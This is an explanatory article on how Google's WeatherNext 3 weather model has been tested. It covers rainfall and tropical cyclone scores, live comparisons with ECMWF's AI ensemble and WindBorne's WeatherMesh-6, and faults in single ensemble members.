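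They compared the PARDIG output with ENS in this way, using six-hour totals. The PARDIG output's performance relative to ENS didn't get systematically worse as the patches grew, for either averages or maxima. ENS is a demanding comparison because its equations produce connected rain systems in every member, whereas WeatherNext 3 had to learn how rain in different places varies together. If WeatherNext 3's good scores at single points had come from scattering rain too randomly, its lead should have shrunk over large patches.

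The regional maximum tests a different skill. If a model predicts a violent storm 30 km from where it occurs, the forecast is wrong at both places, but the largest amount predicted for a region containing both can still be right. That is often enough for an emergency service to decide which district should have pumps and crews ready, even if it's too early to know which village will flood.

IMERG is a poor reference for such maxima because it underestimates the heaviest rain and often misplaces it. A forecast with a realistic peak could therefore score worse than one whose peak is too weak. Comparing regional maxima with MRMS would be a better test, at least for the US.

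The patches are also not real catchments. Water from a steep valley can reach a town within an hour, while a large river may respond to several days of rain, so six-hour totals suit neither well. A flood forecast also depends on how wet the soil is, how much snow is melting and how full the river already is. The regional scores support using WeatherNext 3 as the rainfall input to a flood model. A more direct test would run such a model with rain from WeatherNext 3 and from ENS, then compare the predicted river levels with measured ones.

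## Checking the tropical cyclone forecasts

Google's AI models gave the best track forecasts of any single model in the US National Hurricane Center's 2025 comparison, and they led again in 2026. But most of those forecasts came from versions older than WeatherNext 3. The main published evidence for WeatherNext 3 is a test on storms from 2024, in which it was slightly more accurate than WeatherNext 2.

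### What the model predicts for each storm

Most weather models forecast wind and pressure on a grid, and a separate program then searches the forecast for storms. It looks for a centre of low pressure with winds circling it and takes the strongest wind nearby as the storm's intensity. On a coarse grid, that wind is usually too weak.

WeatherNext 3 predicts a storm's properties directly, because Google trained it on records of past storms as well as on weather maps. For every ensemble member, the forecast includes a table listing each storm's position at six-hour intervals. The table also gives the highest sustained wind (a one-minute average), the lowest pressure, the distance from the centre to the strongest wind, and how far 34-, 50- and 64-knot winds extend in each of four directions.

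The 28 km grid on which the model represents storms therefore doesn't limit the predicted strength. The model was trained on ECMWF's data to produce the ordinary wind maps in the same forecast, so those maps may show a weaker storm than the table does.

### Scoring a forecast that arrives late

Rasp and colleagues scored the storm forecasts against the worldwide archive of storm records, using the National Hurricane Center's rules. They counted a case only if both models predicted the storm at that time and the archive also contained it. For example, if a storm still exists on day four in WeatherNext 3's forecast but has already died out in WeatherNext 2's, neither model gets a score for that day. Without this rule, a model could improve its average by losing track of the storms hardest to forecast.

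Missed storms and false alarms don't affect the scores, so the scores can't show whether WeatherNext 3 is better at predicting which clusters of thunderstorms will become tropical cyclones. The test also leaves out times when the archive doesn't class the system as tropical or subtropical, such as after a hurricane has turned into an ordinary mid-latitude storm.

Another rule deals with late model runs. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours, three hours after the forecast's nominal start time. *Forecast Verification Report*, NHC's review of the 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the 12 UTC forecast, which NHC releases at 15 UTC. The main American global model doesn't finish its 12 UTC run until about 16 UTC, so forecasters have to use the 06 UTC run.

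By then they know where the storm was at 12 UTC. If the 06 UTC run put it 30 km too far east, a program shifts the forecast track west to start from the observed position, and adjusts the storm's strength in the same way. Google applied a similar correction to WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3, using forecasts from the previous six-hourly run. The test therefore did not measure any benefit from WeatherNext 3's ability to start a new forecast every hour.

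### The 2024 comparison with WeatherNext 2

WeatherNext 3 had slightly smaller errors than WeatherNext 2 in both track and strength, and the gains were consistent across lead times. The comparison covered storms in every ocean and used the average of each model's ensemble. Forecasts of storm size improved more, mainly between one and three days ahead. Rasp and colleagues measured size by how far 34-knot (63 km/h) winds reach, and averaged the error over the four directions.

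The paper's introduction says WeatherNext 3 "substantially improves" on its predecessor's cyclone forecasts. The results section calls the gains in forecasting track and strength "relatively small", which fits the data better.

The larger gain in forecasting size is useful because winds of 34 knots arrive long before the centre and can stop people from preparing. But Cangialosi and colleagues warn that even NHC's revised records are less certain for wind radii, which describe a storm's size, than for position and strength. Google also changed how it fills gaps in these records for training, so some of the improvement may come from that change rather than from the larger network.

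### An ensemble that is too narrow

The members of WeatherNext 3's ensemble are too alike in their forecasts of storm strength and size. To measure this, Rasp and colleagues compared the spread of the members with the error of their average:

$$r=\frac{\text{spread of the members}}{\text{error of their average}}.$$

In a well-calibrated ensemble, $r$ is close to 1 over many forecasts. A value below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. WeatherNext 3 generally had a lower $r$ than WeatherNext 2 for strength and for the reach of 34- and 50-knot winds. The results for 64-knot winds were mixed. For position, its $r$ was slightly worse than WeatherNext 2's at short lead times and slightly better at long ones.

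An ensemble that is too narrow can have an accurate average and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the average forecast is for winds of 100 km/h, 19 km/h short of hurricane strength, and such forecasts are typically wrong by 20 km/h. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a hurricane is about 17%. An ensemble with a spread of only 14 km/h would give a chance of about 9%, so an emergency manager who acts at 15% would not act, even though the real chance is above that threshold.

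Rasp and colleagues suggest that the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone data. The archive's nearly 5,000 storms are very little data for a network of this size. If the network partly memorised them, it would have learned too small a spread, and dropout may not add enough spread to correct this.

Another possible cause is that WeatherNext 3 combines two separately trained networks, while WeatherNext 2 combines four. Calculating $r$ for storms from the training years would help tell the two explanations apart. If $r$ were close to 1 for those storms and much lower for 2024, overfitting would be the more likely cause.

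### Which version made which forecast

News reports usually refer to "Google DeepMind" or "the DeepMind model", regardless of which version made the forecast. The *Nature* paper by Alet and colleagues describes the version called WeatherNext Cyclones. WeatherNext 2 is nearly the same model, trained in the same way but with wind at 100 m added. Rasp and colleagues found the two extremely similar in accuracy.

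| Storms | Google version | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | WeatherNext Cyclones | Test on past storms |
| 2024 | WeatherNext 3 and WeatherNext 2 | Test on past storms |
| 2025 season | WeatherNext Cyclones, possibly WeatherNext 2 from October | Live forecasts |
| 2026, to 6 September | Not specified, but almost entirely before the release of WeatherNext 3 | Live forecasts |
| Isaias, October 2026 | Several versions, with no separate result for WeatherNext 3 | Live forecasts |

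Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* identifies the downloadable model as the one that ran live in the 2025 Atlantic season. NHC adjusted the model's forecasts for late arrival and listed them as GDMI. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), WeatherNext 2 went into operation in October 2025, so it isn't certain which model made the late-October forecasts.

### The *Nature* paper

Google DeepMind says the *Nature* paper, published in August 2026, shows a gain of more than a day in forecast lead time. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones predicted track, strength and wind structure three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. Its typical three-day error was around 100 km in position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in strength. Google estimates that the gain equals about a decade of progress at the pace of the past 20 years.

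Forecasters used to need two kinds of model to predict tropical cyclones. Global models were better at predicting the large-scale winds that steer a storm, while regional models with much finer grids were better at predicting its strength. WeatherNext Cyclones does both on a 28 km grid, and a small version also does well on a 111 km grid. Google's researchers say they don't fully understand how such coarse data can be enough.

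### The 2025 season

The table uses NHC's figures to check live forecasts. It gives average track errors in kilometres, converted from the nautical miles that Cangialosi and colleagues report. "ECMWF" is the centre's single physics-based forecast. Within each ocean, all three columns cover the same forecasts.

| Days ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: Google | Atlantic: ECMWF | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: Google | Eastern Pacific: ECMWF |
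|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 49 | 70 | 51 | 51 | 65 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 121 | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| 3 | 151 | 123 | 190 | 97 | 84 | 131 |
| 4 | 211 | 207 | 234 | 144 | 105 | 185 |
| 5 | 312 | 321 | 323 | 207 | 162 | 252 |

In the Atlantic, Google's three-day error of 123 km was almost the same as ECMWF's two-day error of 121 km. This agrees well with the one-day gain in the *Nature* paper. The two models were equally accurate there by day five, but in the eastern Pacific Google's advantage lasted through day five.

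Google's model also beat NHC's official forecast by 18% at three days in the Atlantic and by 22% at five days in the eastern Pacific. NHC's forecasters had newer observations than those used in Google's model run, and they could see Google's forecast when they wrote their own. Some of the official forecast's accuracy may therefore have come from Google's model.

NHC also compares errors with those of a simple statistical model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. Skill is the percentage improvement over that baseline:

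$$s=100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}.$$

Here $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ is the forecast's. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the baseline's error averaged 544 km. Relative to that baseline, Google's model had a skill of 77%, compared with 72% for NHC and 65% for ECMWF.

Google's lead was smaller for storm strength. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, its average error was 27 km/h, the same as NHC's. In the eastern Pacific it was 24 km/h, compared with 19 km/h for NHC, and American regional hurricane models beat Google's from 60 hours onwards. ECMWF's physics-based forecast had an error of 55 km/h in the Atlantic, only slightly below the statistical baseline's 57 km/h.

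The Atlantic errors were well above the 20 km/h in the *Nature* paper, partly because 2025 was a hard season to forecast. It had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in 24 hours. Three of the season's five hurricanes reached Category 5, the highest on the US scale of hurricane strength.

One of them was Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October. Four days earlier, NHC had predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its track forecast was off by only 20 km. NOAA, the US agency that includes NHC, rates Google's model as the best model for Melissa's track, and as level with or slightly better than the official forecast. Google DeepMind says its model also helped NHC predict the storm's rapid intensification.

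The track comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because Google's model wasn't available at the start of the season. For forecasts five days ahead, it covers only 59 in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

Many of the people checking Google's forecasts have worked with Google. Two of the NHC report's four authors, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Its other co-authors include James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures described below, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias. The error calculations follow fixed rules, though, which leaves little room for favouritism.

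### The 2026 season

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports Franklin's results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Google's track forecasts had the smallest errors of all the models in the comparison, which didn't include ECMWF's. Google's five-day errors were up to 30% smaller than NHC's. For scale, 30% of NHC's average five-day error in the eastern Pacific in 2025 is about 60 km.

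Google's model predicted storm strength about as accurately as NHC did. The best strength forecasts came from a method called HCCA, which combines several models and corrects each one for its recent errors.

Google released WeatherNext 3 three days before this comparison ended. Lowry calls it the newest, experimental system and doesn't say which version supplied the forecasts that Franklin scored. In August, Google DeepMind described the year's cyclone forecasts as an ensemble of 1,000 members and illustrated them with WeatherNext Cyclones, whereas WeatherNext 3 normally produces 64 members. The season's results up to early September are therefore evidence for Google's general method, but not for the new model.

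The larger ensemble is useful for rare events. If an outcome has a 1 in 200 chance, about five of 1,000 members should show it, but there is only a 27% chance that at least one of 64 members will. Adding members doesn't correct a spread that is too narrow, however, because the extra forecasts would also be too similar.

The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) attributes the quiet Atlantic and busy Pacific to a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane didn't form until October, so the results up to 6 September don't cover any Atlantic hurricanes.

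By mid-October, Google's track forecasts were still more accurate than NHC's across both oceans. NHC published its review of 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its final figures for 2026 are probably several months away.

### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias, that one Atlantic hurricane, reached winds of 120 mph (193 km/h) and made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Conventional models had first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google's model favoured the western Panhandle from the start.

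The models also differed on when the storm would make landfall. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes an analysis by HurriLab, Hogsett's company. Three days ahead, Google's models predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and were also the closest on location. The American and European physics-based ensembles put landfall at least 24 hours too late, which could have led people to think they had an extra day to leave.

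HurriLab ranked the ensembles with the fair energy score, which extends the fair version of CRPS from single numbers to positions on a map:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(x_i,y)-\frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}d(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two positions, $x_i$ is the storm's position in member $i$, and $y$ is its actual position. A lower score is better. If every member puts the storm 100 km too far west, the score is 100 km. If half of a large ensemble puts it 100 km too far west and the other half 100 km too far east, the score is about 50 km. Close agreement between members therefore improves the score only if they agree on roughly the right place.

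Google's models had the best scores at every lead time, followed by ECMWF's AI ensemble and a new American AI ensemble. The physics-based ensembles scored much worse, and their track errors were more than twice the five-year average.

All the current Google versions scored almost the same. WeatherNext 3 was probably among them, and if so, it did very well on Isaias but no better than the older models. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that Google's model did worse on strength than NHC's own blend of forecasts.

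A single storm provides much less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. NHC issues 28 forecasts for a storm that lasts a week, but the same surrounding winds steer the storm throughout, so a model that gets those winds wrong can be wrong many times in a row. Isaias does show that the physics-based ensembles can fail badly when AI models don't, and the difference affected which coast had to prepare. But one storm can't show how often that happens. Over the whole 2025 Atlantic season, ECMWF's physics-based model was as accurate as Google's five days ahead.

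A model can also forecast a cyclone's track well but its strength poorly. Lowry describes ECMWF's AI model as very promising on track in 2025 but worse than a simple statistical baseline on strength. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that reduced the model's strength error to about a third of its previous level in tests on 2025 storms. Maier-Gerber and colleagues developed the correction for the single AI forecast, and ECMWF was still testing it on the ensemble during the 2026 season.

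### How forecasters use the guidance

NHC began using AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Brennan told Meszaros that its forecasters use a blend of the best models, both AI and conventional, because each storm is difficult in a different way.

Forecasters also try to keep successive forecasts consistent. A model's predicted landfall can shift a long way in one six-hour update and shift back in the next. If officials followed every change, they might order an evacuation, cancel it and then order it again. Forecasters therefore tend to move the official track gradually until they are confident that a change will last, even if this makes the forecast somewhat less accurate.

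Average track error doesn't show how much a storm's predicted track changes from one forecast to the next, because it treats each forecast separately. Lowry reports that for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, Google's forecasts had much lower track errors than any competitor's, including NHC's, but their predicted track at first shifted far more than the official one.

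Forecasters also find it hard to tell when to distrust an AI model. With a physics-based model, they can sometimes trace a bad track forecast to a particular fault, such as a storm that starts out too weak. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why Google's model gets the right answer makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable".

NHC draws its best-known map, the forecast cone, from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of its own track errors over the previous five years. For a three-day Atlantic forecast in 2026, Cangialosi and colleagues give a radius of 176 km. The cone doesn't use the spread of any ensemble, so that circle is the same size whether the models' tracks are close together or split between Louisiana and Florida. Forecasters have to look at the ensembles to see how uncertain the forecast for a particular storm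 is.

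## Comparing live forecasts with rival models

Google's hurricane forecasts have two seasons of live scores, mostly from older versions. The main live evidence for WeatherNext 3's everyday weather forecasts comes from a six-week test that Google ran in summer 2026 and a public leaderboard from Brightband, an AI forecasting company. WeatherNext 3 came first in both.

### Why live scoring is harder to game

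Developers who test a model on a past year can try several versions and publish the one that scores best, even if they kept that year out of the training data. If ten versions are equally good but luck typically moves each one's score up or down by 1%, the best scorer will look about 1.5% better than it really is. In a live test, developers have to issue the forecast before the weather happens, so they can't choose the version afterwards.

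A test on a past year can also give a model better inputs than it would have had at the time. Li and colleagues note that existing benchmarks rely mainly on reanalyses such as ERA5, which are released after a delay. Cheon's small ensemble lost accuracy on the first day when it started from ECMWF's operational analysis rather than a reanalysis. A live forecast has to use whatever data have arrived, even if a satellite has just failed or ECMWF has just changed its system.

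Live scoring doesn't prevent selective reporting, since a company can still advertise the month or the variable in which its model did best.

### Google's six-week test

Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with AIFS ENS, WeatherNext 2 and ENS, using forecasts with nominal starts at 00 and 12 UTC from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The main rival was AIFS ENS version 2, which ECMWF had introduced on 12 May.

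The "quasi-real time" test was less strict than a true live contest. Google trained the production model on data up to 30 June, so the model can't have been ready for a forecast starting at midnight that night. Google must have run at least the first forecasts later, from stored inputs. Lead time was also counted from the nominal start, so delivering a forecast late didn't lower a model's score. The training data still excluded the weather being forecast, which is the most important safeguard.

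WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS than AIFS ENS for every upper-air variable, by about 10% on average in the first week. That is equivalent to about half a day of lead time, using the rough conversion that Rasp and colleagues applied to WeatherNext 2.

At airport stations that Google had kept out of training, WeatherNext 3's station output head predicted temperature and humidity with substantially smaller errors than AIFS ENS. Its wind forecasts were about 5% better than those of both AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2. AIFS ENS was about level with WeatherNext 2 on temperature and slightly worse on wind. As in the 2024 test, the only local correction to the rival forecasts was for height, so a weather service that already corrects AIFS ENS would see a smaller gap.

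The rain results also favour WeatherNext 3. The output trained on PARDIG had the lowest CRPS against US radar. At rain gauges, the PARDIG and IMERG outputs were about equal and well ahead of AIFS ENS, which did better than WeatherNext 2 and ENS. NASA hadn't yet produced the final IMERG data for these weeks, so the test left out the reference against which WeatherNext 3 had shown its largest gains in 2024.

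These rain scores are noisy, especially the radar ones, which cover only the contiguous US. The six weeks contain 84 start times, compared with 732 in the 2024 test. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so it should be about $\sqrt{732/84} \approx 3$ times as large here. Successive forecasts also cover much of the same weather, so both tests have fewer independent cases than start times. Rasp and colleagues say the main trends are clear but warn against reading much into small differences.

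All the forecasts also started in the northern summer. Most weather stations are in the northern hemisphere, so the station scores give little evidence of how well the models predict winter frosts, and the US radar scores include no winter storms.

### How regridding widened the surface gap

Rasp and colleagues also scored both models' forecasts of temperature, wind and other surface quantities against the HRES starting fields on a 0.1° grid. WeatherNext 3 had a large lead, but part of it came from how the data were put on that grid.

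Google's model and AIFS ENS start from the same ECMWF data, which have a spacing of about 9 km. Google converts these data directly to its own grids. For AIFS ENS, ECMWF first converts them to that model's grid of about 31 km and then interpolates to 0.25°. The extra step smooths out local detail.

Suppose a narrow ridge is 4 °C in the 9 km data, while the average over the surrounding 31 km is 8 °C. AIFS ENS starts with about 8 °C there. If it correctly predicts no change in temperature, its forecast is still about 4 °C away from the reference.

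In the 2024 test, Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 2 only at the points that both grids share, which removed the effect of interpolation. The same check hardly changed the scores of AIFS ENS, probably because its starting values differ from the reference even at those points. They therefore also scored AIFS ENS against its own starting fields on the 0.25° grid, and its CRPS fell substantially. WeatherNext 3 still led for most variables and lead times, but by less. They didn't repeat this check for sunlight, so the size of the lead there is less certain.

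Both comparisons are somewhat biased. The first penalises AIFS ENS for its coarse grid, which is reasonable when judging the forecasts users receive, but not when judging how well the model predicts change. The second favours AIFS ENS because its reference is smoother than WeatherNext 3's, and smoother fields are easier to predict. The upper-air scores also used a separate reference for each model, so WeatherNext 3's 10% lead may be slightly too small. The station tests avoid this problem because both models are scored against the same thermometer readings.

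### ECMWF's upgrade and the WeatherNext 2 baseline

ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system seven weeks before the test began. The training sets for WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS v2 included some data from the new system, but WeatherNext 2's included none. Such a change can greatly affect an AI model's forecasts, as ECMWF found when it fed the new analyses to its older AI model.

WeatherNext 2 may therefore have performed worse than usual, which would exaggerate WeatherNext 3's improvement over it. It would also make AIFS ENS look better than it should compared with WeatherNext 2.

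Rasp and colleagues say that WeatherNext 2's training data end at the end of 2025 when describing the baselines, but at the end of 2024 when describing the live test. Both dates are before the May 2026 upgrade, but ECMWF had also made a major upgrade on 12 November 2024. If the earlier date is correct, WeatherNext 2 was trained on only seven weeks of data from that upgraded system, rather than more than a year, which would make it a weaker baseline. The uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS.

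### Brightband's leaderboard

Google announced WeatherNext 3 as the "most advanced and accurate" model in the world so far, citing Brightband's live evaluations. Such evaluations can show that a model is accurate, but they can't establish that it is the most advanced, which is a matter of judgement.

Brightband runs *Operational WeatherBench*, a live ranking of AI and physics-based models that it updates daily using standard measures and an open toolkit. Gear Live's *Google's WeatherNext 3 Redraws the Forecast Every Hour* (2026) reports that Brightband scores the models against real observations as each forecast cycle finishes, and that Brightband's page listed WeatherNext 3 as the new leader. Gizmodo also reported that the model ranked first.

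The ranking therefore supports Google's claim as of early September, but it is limited evidence of how good the model is. Neither Google nor Gear Live gives the size of the lead or names the models that WeatherNext 3 beat, so the lead may be small or the strongest rivals may be missing. The launch reports also can't show whether WeatherNext 3 was still first in late 2026.

The production model also had a short live record. Its training data ended on 30 June, so it could have had at most about nine weeks of live scores by the announcement on 3 September. Most of those weeks overlap with Google's own test, so the two results, though from different scorers, largely cover the same weather and provide less independent evidence than tests in different seasons would.

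Brightband also develops its own forecasts, according to NeuronFeed, so it competes with Google and has no obvious reason to favor it. The groups may have some contact, since Rasp and colleagues thank a Ryan Keisler, and Brightband's founding team includes a scientist of that name. This isn't evidence of bias, and the open toolkit should make it easier for outsiders to check the scoring.

### Other scores and newer models

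Other public comparisons provide little evidence of how WeatherNext 3's live forecasts compare with those of rival models. The *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026), which the company VIDRAFT described in November, scores daily forecasts of temperature, wind and rain for 24 cities. It includes ECMWF's physics-based and AI models but not WeatherNext 3. VIDRAFT also enters its own model, which blends several global forecasts.

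VIDRAFT compares all the models on the same cases, which is worth copying. Models sometimes miss a day, and a model that happens to miss difficult days could otherwise get a misleadingly good average. But VIDRAFT uses ERA5 as the truth, and ERA5 is a weak check on forecasts for a particular city.

ForecastWatch, a company that measures forecast accuracy, has published awards for June 2025 to May 2026, a period that ended before WeatherNext 3 was released. Its founder, Eric Floehr, writes that AI models are going into use faster than developers are publishing evidence of the models' skill in practice. NSF NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, says no independent benchmark yet shows which AI models are good enough to base decisions on. It is developing one called BEACON.

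ECMWF's AI Weather Quest shows that an open live contest is feasible. ECMWF reports that more than 45 teams took part in the contest's first year. However, the contest covers forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead, beyond WeatherNext 3's 15-day range.

CNFOL, a Chinese financial news site, reported on 10 September that Tianji, a model from the energy company Envision, ranked first on WeatherBench 2. That benchmark tests models on past years, so the ranking doesn't show which model is better live. In November, ECMWF announced in *From observations to forecasts* (2026) that it was bringing AI-DOP into real time. AI-DOP forecasts directly from observations, so live scores could eventually show how much accuracy WeatherNext 3 gains from starting with an analysis.

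### WindBorne's competing claim

WindBorne, a company that flies weather balloons and runs its own AI models, made a similar claim three months before Google did. Its announcement, *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* (June 2026), calls the global version of WeatherMesh-6 the most skilful medium-range model to date, AI or physics-based. Rasp and colleagues cite the announcement in their introduction but don't score WeatherMesh-6.

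| | Google's live test | WindBorne's main test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherMesh-6 |
| Forecast dates | 1 July–11 August 2026 | July 2025–March 2026 |
| Version of ECMWF's AI ensemble | Version 2 | Before version 2 |
| Measure | CRPS | Error of the ensemble average |
| Ensemble members | 64, against 51 | 128, against 51 |
| Lead over ECMWF's AI ensemble | About 10% on average, upper air, first week | Up to 32% |

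WindBorne's 32% is a maximum, while Google's 10% is an average, and WindBorne compared its model with an older version of AIFS ENS, so the larger figure doesn't show that WeatherMesh-6 is the better model. In a separate comparison for January to March 2026, WindBorne reports a lead of 7.4 to 11.4% for wind at 100 m three days ahead, depending on which of its hourly runs it used.

Unlike CRPS, the error of the ensemble average doesn't show whether the members differ by the right amount. WindBorne also reports a lower CRPS than AIFS ENS, but only from a preliminary test covering July 2025.

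WindBorne's larger ensemble explains very little of its lead. In a well-calibrated ensemble of $N$ members, the typical error of the average and the ordinary CRPS depend on the number of members as follows:

$$\text{error of the average}\propto\sqrt{1+\frac1N},\qquad \mathrm{CRPS}\propto 1+\frac1N .$$

Using 128 ensemble members instead of 51 lowers the error of the ensemble average by only about 0.6%. In Google's test, using 64 instead of 51 lowers CRPS by about 0.4%.

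The choice of truth could matter much more. WindBorne says WeatherMesh-6 predicts temperature at 2 m as accurately 4.5 days ahead as ECMWF's physics-based model does one day ahead. WindBorne's benchmarks page uses ERA5 as the truth. If this comparison does too, it penalises ECMWF's forecast for starting from a different analysis.

Suppose ECMWF's forecast has a true error of 0.8 °C after one day, and its analysis typically differs from ERA5 by 1.0 °C for unrelated reasons. Its error measured against ERA5 would be $\sqrt{0.8^2+1.0^2}$, or about 1.3 °C. A model that starts close to ERA5 might not reach that error for several days. WindBorne says its checks against weather stations and its own balloons agree with the ERA5 results, but the benchmarks page gives no figures for those checks.

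WindBorne couldn't compare WeatherMesh-6 directly with WeatherNext 2 because it lacked access to the data. From indirect comparisons, it judged its model to be about as good or slightly better. WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2, so those comparisons don't show whether WeatherMesh-6 is better or worse than WeatherNext 3.

### What a fair match would need

A fair comparison would run the current version of each model on the same days and score both with CRPS, adjusted for the number of ensemble members. It would also need readings from weather stations that neither company had used in training, so both companies would have to disclose which stations they used.

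Anyone scoring these models would have to compare the forecasts available at a given hour, because the models' delays differ so much. WindBorne says its 00 UTC run is ready within 40 minutes, and that ECMWF's forecasts usually arrive between 05 and 06 UTC. Google's paper assumes WeatherNext 3's forecast is available at 07 UTC. By then, WindBorne should have a newer run that includes observations up to 06 UTC. Comparing only the two models' 00 UTC runs would ignore that advantage.

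The delay also gives AIFS ENS a slight advantage over WeatherNext 3 in forecasts for next week, because its run arrives one or two hours earlier than the WeatherNext 3 run with the same nominal start. For the next two days, WeatherNext 3 often has the advantage because Google runs it every hour. At 10 UTC, for example, the newest WeatherNext 3 forecast has a nominal start of 03 UTC, while the newest AIFS ENS forecast starts at 00 UTC.

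Outsiders can already do part of this work with the 2026 WeatherNext 3 forecasts that Google offers for evaluation. Google is adding forecasts for 2024 and 2025, but the production model was trained on weather from those years. Tests on them would be valid only if Google made each year's forecasts with a version trained on data from before that year. Rasp and colleagues trained such versions. For a live comparison, an independent scorer would need to save both companies' forecasts as they come out, preferably through a northern winter as well as a summer.

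## Recognising faults, and forecasting extremes

Most published scores for WeatherNext 3 are computed separately for each place and time, then averaged over a very large number of cases. Such an average can hide ensemble members whose values don't fit together across a map or from hour to hour. Record-breaking weather is also too rare to affect the average much, so these scores barely measure how well the model forecasts it. Rasp and colleagues describe several faults in single members but publish no test on record-breaking weather.

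### What the faults look like

The easiest fault to see is a honeycomb pattern on maps of a single ensemble member. The pattern comes from the network's internal mesh. Nearly every mesh point has six neighbours, so the area closest to it is a hexagon about 120 km across, and the forecast can change slightly from one hexagon to the next.

The pattern appears to some degree in most variables but is worst in the rain maps and the 5 km station maps. Rasp and colleagues used a colour scale that stops at 1 mm of rain an hour, which makes the pattern obvious, so on an ordinary rain map a user may notice it only in areas of drizzle. It is stronger in the PARDIG output than in the IMERG output, which they attribute to PARDIG's sharper forecasts. The average of the 64 members still shows the pattern. The median shows less of it, perhaps partly because the median is zero wherever fewer than half the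 members have rain.

Temperatures in the station output can also jump between the model's six-hour steps. A member may change smoothly from hour 7 to hour 12, then become abruptly warmer or colder over large areas at hour 13. The PARDIG and IMERG outputs have a milder form of this fault. The hourly 10 km fields learned from ECMWF's data have no noticeable jumps.

The jumps occur because a station member tends to be too warm or too cold worldwide, and this bias changes when the program draws a new noise vector for the next step. A map of hour-to-hour temperature change shows the fault. Normally some regions warm while others cool, because it is morning in one place and evening in another. At hour 13, a faulty member warms or cools almost everywhere.

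The 10 km temperature probably avoids the jumps because the network calculates it as the value at hour 12 plus a change. The station output head doesn't receive its own earlier temperatures, so its value at hour 13 isn't directly tied to its value at hour 12.

### Why training allows them

CRPS training scores each place and hour separately, so it doesn't directly penalise wrong relations between them. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 10 mm of rain to each of two neighbouring towns or to miss them both. The network makes two forecasts, one with rain in both towns and one with none in either.

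If the two forecasts swap their values for the second town, each then predicts rain in only one town, which can't happen. But each town still has one wet forecast and one dry one, so the training loss doesn't change.

The small noise vector keeps most of the output coherent anyway, though Alet and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee coherence. The station output also lacks the penalty on global averages that Google used for rain and cloud.

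### When a user needs whole members

These faults do not necessarily spoil a forecast for one place and hour. Suppose four members forecast the following temperatures for a vineyard on a spring night, when the real temperature will hardly change within the hour.

| Member | Hour 12 | Hour 13 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 °C | 1 °C |
| B | 1 °C | 3 °C |
| C | 2 °C | −1 °C |
| D | 3 °C | 2 °C |

The same four temperatures occur at both hours, so the median is 1.5 °C and the chance of frost is 25% at each. Both figures can be sound even though member C shows a sudden drop of 3 °C that won't happen.

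The problem arises when a user combines the hours. Members A and C each have frost at one of the two hours, so the ensemble gives a 50% chance of frost in at least one of them. If each member had stayed at its first temperature, the chance would have been 25%. Nightly minimums and daily maximums calculated from single station members can therefore be too extreme.

Rasp and colleagues found that the median and other quantiles were largely free of these faults. The station output remains useful for most users, who want a likely temperature or the chance of passing a threshold. In Antarctica, however, there are too few observations to constrain the station output, and even the quantiles have visible faults. The 10 km temperature is probably the safer choice there.

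Some uses depend on how the weather varies together in different places. A flood forecaster needs the total rain over a river basin, and a power company may need the total output of several wind farms. If $n$ farms each have an uncertainty of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the uncertainty of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sigma\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

For ten farms with an uncertainty of 20 MW each, the total is uncertain by 63 MW if the farms vary independently, 148 MW if the correlation is 0.5, and 200 MW if they all rise and fall together. The forecast for each farm is the same in all three cases.

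The company therefore can't get a cautious estimate of the total by adding up cautious estimates for each farm, because that assumes all ten have a bad hour together. It has to convert wind to power and add up the farms within each member, then look at the spread of the 64 totals. Wind members are better suited to this than station temperatures, because they come from the 10 km output without noticeable jumps. For rain over a basin, the main reassurance is that WeatherNext 3 still beat ENS when Rasp and colleagues scored larger areas.

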